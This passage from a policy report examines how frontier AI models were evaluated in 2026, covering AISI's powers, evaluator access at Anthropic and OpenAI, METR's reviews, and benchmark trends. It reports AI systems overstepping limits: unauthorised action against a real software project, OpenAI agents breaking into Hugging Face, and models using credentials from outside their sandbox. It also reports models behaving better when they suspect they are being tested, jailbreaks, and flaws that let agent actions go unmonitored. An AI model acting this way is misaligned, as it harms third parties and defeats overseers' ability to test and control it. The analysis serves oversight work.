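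AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on this subject on 16 June 2026. One member said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The member wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models, that the government had advised British companies on how to protect themselves, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors.

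Both models were offline by the time of the debate, but only because of the US export-control order. The British government had known about weaknesses in them before the launch but had no comparable power to act.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) cites this promise and argues that AISI has the technical expertise to become the regulator. In March 2025 a junior minister, Clark, said in a written answer that the government still had a clear ambition to legislate (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (*AI Security Institute*,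 2025).

That approach works reasonably well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can judge, but badly for a model that can attack computer networks of every kind, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for it. The government's position softened after the incidents of summer 2026, and ITPro's *Reports* notes that Narayan said in August he would consider regulation to require testing before release.

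There are also good reasons to keep AISI from becoming a regulator. A company may let AISI's red team look for faults because it gets private advice that improves its product. If AISI's findings could stop a launch, the company would have a reason to dispute them and to share as little as the law allowed. AISI's scientists would spend more time defending their methods to lawyers and might avoid new, uncertain tests in favour of ones that would stand up in court. Britain also has limited influence over developers, which are mostly American, and a company could respond to strict rules by launching later in Britain or not at all.

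In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended instead that AISI become an independent body at arm's length from ministers and concentrate on science rather than regulation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarises the report, to which people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed. Their employers had an obvious interest in keeping AISI from becoming their regulator. But there is a separate reason to make AISI independent of ministers, who have changed its name, focus and place in government in less than four years, all without legislation.

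A fully separate body would have drawbacks too. AISI works with the intelligence agencies, and it can reach the prime minister quickly because it is nearby. A separate body might lose both advantages. Setting one up would also take time and might drive away more staff.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch offers a possible compromise. It belongs to the transport department, but the law protects its investigations from interference. It finds out why an aircraft crashed and makes recommendations, and a separate regulator decides whether to ground other aircraft. AISI could stay where it is on similar terms, with a legal duty to investigate and a legal right to test models before release. A regulator or minister would decide whether to stop a release and be accountable for that decision. AISI's scientists could then report their findings without also having to judge whether those findings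 justified stopping a release.

### Who reviews AISI?

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model took unauthorised action against a real software project during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, although no harm resulted.

AISI made the incident public within about a week and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October.

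AISI responded promptly and fairly openly, but it largely investigated itself and decided for itself when it was safe to start again. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, helped with the improvements, so it could not later review them as a complete outsider. Anthropic separately analysed its model's behaviour, but a developer has an interest in finding that the tester's arrangements were to blame. People reasonably ask for an independent check when an AI company investigates its own mistakes, and the same applies to a government institute.

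Parliament has not filled this gap in oversight. Onwurah's September letter asked Narayan several detailed questions about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but none about AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month. Another Commons committee had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, its chair, Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and jobs, so the delay was not an attempt to avoid questions about the incident, but difficulty arranging meetings makes it hard for MPs to supervise the institute.

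Ordinary scientific review covers part of AISI's work, such as its study of how chatbots persuade people, which appeared in *Science*. But journals cannot review secret tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a mistake could do the most damage. A small group of outside specialists with security clearance could examine the plans for these tests in advance, investigate when something went wrong and publish a summary of its conclusions. The group would need to report to Parliament as well as to ministers, because ministers are responsible for AISI and would share the embarrassment if it failed.

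## Access to unreleased models and the right to publish

Like AISI, nearly every outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer's terms affect what the evaluator can find out and how much of it the public will hear. Those terms changed quickly in 2026. The White House briefly asked American companies to stop sharing new models with AISI, while Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

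### What evaluators can learn from each kind of access

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's computer network. Anyone with an account can check whether the released product refuses to help, and whether well-known tricks get round the refusal. These checks are a fair test of what an ordinary customer could do, but they come too late to affect the release, and a refusal is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

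To find that out, an evaluator needs deeper access through the company's interface, which may include an early version of the model or one with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, with evaluators using their own methods. The subjects tested for GPT-5 included deception, planning laboratory work and cyberattacks.

Evaluators also need time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. Its testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack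 worked about half the time. A team with only a few days might have stopped after concluding that the flaws could not be exploited.

Even a long series of tests may not show why a model behaved as it did. A model may fail to attack a hospital in a test because it lacks the ability, or because it has recognised the test and is holding back. To tell the difference, evaluators need access to the model's internal workings, such as the activity inside its network, its unedited written reasoning, and checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Four companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

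Access to training data also gives an evaluator a better chance of telling whether training has made a model safer or simply taught it to do well on companies' safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the two are hard to tell apart.

With access to staff and records, assessors can find out whether the model has already broken into something during the company's own work, and whether anyone noticed. For a review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions from Anthropic, and interviewed key employees. Such evidence does not directly measure a model's abilities, but it can show whether a company's account of its precautions is accurate.

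Preparing records for an outsider can reveal something the company has missed. Anthropic searched its own test records in July 2026 and found three of the four cases of unauthorised access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found the fourth in August, in a set of records the search had overlooked, while they were gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

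### Agreements with governments

CAISI and AISI both depend on voluntary agreements for access to models before their public release. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both. The agreements do not require a company to wait for their experts' approval before releasing a model.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026 that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that they worked. Even if the safeguards were sound, the case suggests that an agreement should cover the version a company intends to release and allow enough time to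 retest it after repairs.

Governments can also interfere with these agreements. In September 2025 the United States and the UK signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology that said they intended to use their expertise in evaluations to "advance our collective security". A year later, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

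Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on The Telegraph and Politico, dates the request to late September. The White House said the United States should be the first to check the systems because their developers were American. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

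The American reason for the request has some merit, because a new model might expose weaknesses in American networks that the government would want to repair before anyone else learned of them. But AISI has several times CAISI's budget, so the request kept new models from the better-equipped tester.

The block lasted no more than about three weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the next day that AISI would again be able to test models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles.

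When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had good reason to be cautious, because the White House had cut AISI off just by asking companies to do it, and could ask again.

AISI's membership of an international network gave it no protection. AISI and CAISI's predecessor were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, which can help them get similar results from the same test. But membership gives them no right of access to any company's models, including unreleased ones. Their first joint test used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone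 could download.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems, roughly as its own risk assessment staff do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR can therefore examine how Anthropic trains and monitors its models much better than it can examine how customers misuse them.

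Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. The final terms are closer to METR's position than Reuters' reporting had suggested.

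Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. In the meantime, outsiders have less assurance that the scrutiny of weapons risks is independent than they have for METR's work.

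One reason to limit an evaluator's access is that attackers could steal the company's secrets from it. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that wants to see a company's secrets will need security close to the company's own, which is expensive for a small non-profit.

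### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

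Their tasks are narrower than the list of resources suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey.

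Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but notes that none makes an assessor responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

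Access to staff is also limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who knows about a problem may also be reluctant to raise it if management has to be told about the conversation.

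OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide information. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they had also worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so they know how such access works in practice.

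The publication terms are better than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its findings. The rule guards against reporting rumors as fact, but it may also prevent Apollo from describing a serious problem it learned about from a reliable witness.

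These terms are better than those of an earlier trial. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. The two groups could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not judge how much was missing. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected the safeguards it had in operation, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

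### How unpublished evidence changed METR's judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that predated the October agreement.

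They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's precautions. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The unpublished examples changed the reason for concluding that the risk was low more than they changed the conclusion itself. If the risk is low because monitoring is good, a more capable model may also be safe under the same monitoring, but if it is low because the model's ability is limited, the conclusion will stop holding as models improve. A minister who had only the public report could easily have planned on the assumption that monitoring was the reason.

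Two weeks later METR published a second review, of Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this speedup because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone was ready for them. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

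*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In public, the company said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it made the speed-up seem clearly below two when the company was uncertain.

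METR also made its own assessment, based on internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks. Most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers had to rely on its judgement far more than it considered ideal.

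METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it saw more detailed information. Even experts with unusual access can therefore reach different conclusions depending on when they stop looking, which is a good reason to let others check their evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Cotra argues for publication, saying that scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and cannot develop safety standards if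 they must rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see.

McCandlish's argument applies best to technical details of what speeds up research. It is much weaker for evidence about failures, such as how often a monitor misses dangerous behaviour, because this evidence would help rivals little unless it also showed them how to train a better model. If evidence is too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could examine the same material and say whether it agreed with the first. AISI would be an obvious candidate because it already handles secret information.

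The two METR reviews also show that legal rights don't reliably predict what the public will learn. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but redacted nothing. The research assessment drew on far more internal data, and Anthropic removed much of it. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, including more that the company wants to keep confidential.

### Which evaluators are independent, and of whom?

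The table compares evaluators with the two international assessment bodies. Among the evaluators, only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to demand access.

| Body | Who grants access? | Who can withdraw it? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers, voluntarily | Developers, or the White House through pressure on them | UK government | AISI and ministers; some findings go only to companies and government agencies |
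| CAISI | Developers, voluntarily | Developers | US government | US government |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; AI companies also provide model access and tokens | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Donors in METR's case; OpenAI provides tools and computing power | The assessors, subject to redactions, delays and limits on scope |
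| EU AI Office | EU law | EU lawmakers | European Union | European Commission |
| International AI Safety Report | No special access | Does not apply | Mainly the UK government | The chair and writers |
| UN Scientific Panel | No special access | Does not apply | The UN and voluntary donors | The panel's members |

METR depends on AI companies less for funding than for access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it tokens (the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to lose a company's tokens.

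METR could not easily replace its access to Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement, which gives METR a reason to avoid needless quarrels. So far there is little sign that this has softened METR's conclusions. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disclosed how much the company redacted. But a less critical evaluator might find it easier to get invited, and the public would never see the reviews that a rejected evaluator would have written.

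AISI faces more obstacles than METR in testing models and publishing results, because the US government can press a developer not to share a model and British ministers can keep a result private. CAISI also needs developers' cooperation, and it is part of a government with its own interest in how American companies appear. Neither institute can therefore fully replace METR, although both can examine national security risks using information that a non-profit would probably never see.

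The AI Office has the strongest protection against a company that withdraws its cooperation, though as a regulator it may get less voluntary help.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have more control over their own texts than most of these evaluators do, but they depend on what the evaluators can publish. If Anthropic redacts the evidence behind a METR finding, the panel can repeat METR's conclusion but cannot assess whether the evidence supports it.

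A legal right to test models would protect evaluators from losing access, but it would not by itself give them the right to publish. Every access agreement could at least let the evaluator disclose that the company removed something from a report and say whether the removal affected the conclusions. METR already has this right at Anthropic, and using it reveals no trade secrets.

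## Tracking and forecasting a fast-changing technology

Governments use an assessment for months or years after its authors finish it, so they need to know where AI is going as well as what it can do now. Assessors judge where it is going mainly from benchmark scores, the length of the tasks that AI can finish, the computing power it uses and experts' forecasts. Any of this evidence can mislead readers who don't know how researchers produced it.

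### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to one model after another. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and about 95% by 2026, according to the United Nations report. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 hard questions from many academic subjects, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

The simplest way to project a test score is to extend its past trend in a straight line. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 2.3 percentage points a month, and at that rate it would reach 100% in another two years. After that the trend line would be useless, because a score cannot pass 100% however much AI improves. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, at which point it can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one.

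AI models can saturate a benchmark within months. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. By June, the company's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can take over from saturated ones. The index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards, which is better evidence of faster progress than any single test provides. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4 and the runner-up, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 169.8. The gap equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, but an official could not tell from either score what the models can do.

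A model may also score well because it has seen the answers. Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, and a model with a search engine can look up the answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* explains that the exam's makers kept some questions private to check whether models did suspiciously well on the public ones. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model with web search, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. A second model checked the transcripts for answers that had slipped through, according to the summary *Humanity's Last Exam*.

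Using private test questions risks exposing them, because the tester must send them to the company's computers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

Even without a benchmark's answers, a developer can train a model on similar puzzles. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the model must work out for itself, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The foundation behind the benchmark credited better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first of these models that Anthropic developed after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over an earlier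 model. It did well on games with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

As in AISI's tests, scores also depend on the scaffold. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 97.7% with its provider's own, according to Mowshowitz. Companies' comparisons can also run models at different settings. In one coding comparison, Anthropic's model ran at a very high effort setting and Google's at a medium one (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

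The hardest problem to correct is that models increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this improvement may reflect better behaviour under observation, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

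Suspicion can also lower a model's score for ability. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, Fable 5.2 treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as traps. It did poorly, partly because it placed small orders without bulk discounts. An assessor therefore cannot assume that recognizing a test always shifts a model's results in the same direction.

Finally, readers may misinterpret a high score. Scale AI warns that doing well on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert knowledge on closed questions but not an ability to do research alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

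### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has a measure closer to ordinary work. Its researchers estimate how long software and research tasks take a human expert, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, so a model with a one-hour horizon completes roughly half the tasks that take an expert an hour.

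A time horizon has no maximum, and it has grown roughly exponentially, so analysts describe it by its doubling time. The UN panel's members report that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. In one of their charts, the doubling time is 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024.

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In a year, it grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven.

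| Period | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, about the time the UN panel had for its first report | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 months, from that report to the next one in May 2027 | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 years, about one IPCC cycle | About 262,000 times | About 1,250 times |

Suppose a model can finish one-hour tasks today. After six years at the slower rate, it could finish tasks of 1,250 hours, or seven to eight months of full-time work. At the faster rate, it could finish tasks of 262,000 hours, or more than a century of one person's work. Even at the slower rate, a report from the start of a six-year cycle would be nearly useless by the end.

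The six-year figures are too uncertain to rely on, because a difference of three months in the doubling time changes them by a factor of about 210, compared with 2.4 for the one-year result. The measure would also stop working long before six years had passed, because nobody can time human experts on tasks that take a century. For planning a year ahead, the range of 3.3 to 8 times is wide but still useful.

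The time horizon also covers only part of what people do at work. It is measured mostly on software tasks, where a program can often check the result, and it is based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in many jobs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones.

Others can omit these limits when they repeat the finding. Business Standard reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, which leaves out that the finding covers only certain software tasks and confuses task length with difficulty. The panel is partly to blame, because the note to its chart describes METR's benchmark as a measure of "complexity".

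### Computing power

Tests show what a model could do at the time of testing. Tracking computing power gives earlier notice, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they train the models that will use them. Assessors can count chips, estimate the computation used to train a model, or track spending.

The panel's members track investment. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle invested roughly $150 billion in 2023 and are expected to invest about $770 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 72% a year. Six more years at that rate would bring their investment to about $20 trillion a year, around two-thirds of current US economic output. Growth will almost certainly slow well before that. If AI's ability to complete longer tasks depends on more computing power, progress there would slow too, unless better methods made up the difference.

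Investment is only a rough guide to AI's abilities. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, and the amount of computing power a dollar buys changes with chip prices. Developers also find ways to get better results from the same computation. The panel's members expect shortages of energy and high-quality data to hold back progress, and counting the chips on order would not reveal either shortage.

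### Forecasts and scenarios

People can consider things a trend line leaves out, such as a new law or an electricity shortage. Researchers who collect forecasts usually ask many people for a number or a probability and report the median.

The UN panel's members cite a large forecasting exercise involving economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The economists' median forecast was that American productivity would grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was within each scenario, so the forecasters differed less about how fast AI would improve than about how it would affect the economy. A single median would not have shown this.

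The example also shows how easily a forecast's meaning can change when it is repeated. In a footnote, the panel's members describe the 1.2% as total productivity growth, but in the main text they call it AI's contribution to that growth. The two are very different, since productivity would grow somewhat without AI.

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. For example, several AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, much earlier than many experts had predicted. The most aggressive forecasts are not always the best, though they can seem so because people remember surprising successes more easily than failed predictions.

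A scenario describes a possible future and the conditions that would lead to it, usually without a probability. Bengio and colleagues consider three scenarios plausible up to 2030: progress could slow, continue or accelerate. The UN panel's members list short-term, medium-term and long-term developments but do not say how many years each term covers. Their short-term list includes "early agentic systems handling real-world tasks", which already existed when the report came out. Their long-term list includes AI agents that improve themselves.

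The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

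Bengio and colleagues' three possibilities cover almost everything that could happen, so no outcome could prove them wrong. They are still useful for checking whether a policy would work in very different futures. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much more useful to a minister deciding when to act, and by the end of 2027 everyone will know whether it was right. But it is the judgement of a small group that changed its mind a lot in a short time.

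Its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up one company's research. Such estimates are uncertain, as METR found at Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to METR an estimated speed-up of 1.9 times, and METR also thought 3 times possible. If all of the company's research sped up equally, a year's progress would take about six months at 1.9 times and four months at 3 times.

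### Should an official panel publish probabilities?

The best reason to publish probabilities is that words like "plausible" are too vague to plan with. One reader may take the word to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance. Readers disagree in this way about the IPCC's terms when no number accompanies them. A government deciding whether to redesign its training programmes before 2028 needs to know which chance is meant. Numbers also let readers check a panel's record and learn how far to trust it.

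The case against giving probabilities is strongest for extreme risks. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively escape human control will become a significant risk. There are few past cases to calculate a probability from, and under the IPCC's guidance, authors should not give one when the evidence is limited and agreement is low. An official figure of 10%, for example, would appear in laws and speeches without the doubts behind it. On a panel as varied as the UN's, the figure would also average the guesses of people who had studied the subject for years with those of people who had not.

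An official panel might also be reluctant to revise its forecasts and keep old ones for too long. A private group can change a forecast by years and explain why, but governments might see the same change by an official panel as a sign of incompetence.

These objections are weaker for some forecasts than for others. A panel could safely publish probabilities on questions whose answers will be known before its next report, such as whether the time horizon of the best model will exceed a certain length. It should show the range of its members' estimates as well as the median, and could collect the estimates privately before any discussion, as the IPCC's guidance suggests. For loss of control, it would do better to describe scenarios, list the signs that each is becoming more likely, and report outside forecasts with the forecasters' names.

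### How quickly a report ages

The UN panel published its figure of 45% for Humanity's Last Exam on 1 July 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic released the models described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The top score seems to have risen by 29 points in just over four months.

The two tests do not match, however. The panel's figure comes from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, and the panel does not say whether the model could use tools such as web search. Tools make a considerable difference on this exam. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them.

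| Date of result | Model | Score | Tools | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Yes | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with another model answering questions it refused | 53.3% | Not stated | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| July 2026 (UN report) | Not named | 45% | Not stated | Scale AI's leaderboard |
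| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Yes | Anthropic |

The closest match for the November score is therefore the April score with tools, which was 9.5 points lower seven months earlier. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the tools or the grading may have changed. The share of questions the best model got wrong fell from 35% to 26%, a substantial improvement but much smaller than a jump in the score from 45% to 74%.

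The 45% figure was also too low when the report came out. Anthropic had published higher scores in April, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* had reported an independent result of 53.3% in June. The panel knew about Mythos Preview, since it wrote at length about the software flaws the model had found. It may have preferred a public leaderboard to a company's own results for a model that few outsiders could use. That would have been defensible, but the panel needed to explain it because it presented 45% as the top score.

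General statements can also go out of date. In July the panel's members listed "complex or multi-step projects" among the things AI still did unreliably. In November Anthropic reported that its new models had helped write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which Mowshowitz says was the work of 1,000 agents. AI could now complete some enormous projects, but Epoch AI's disappointing results on everyday work, from the same month, showed that it was still unreliable at more ordinary ones.

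Other findings from July are likely to last longer, such as AI's uneven performance across languages and the concentration of computing power in two countries. For figures that change quickly, authors can at least give the date, model, tools and tester, and warn readers which way the number is likely to move. The panel gave such a warning once, when it described the RE-Bench results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

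### Annual reports, Key Updates and thematic briefs

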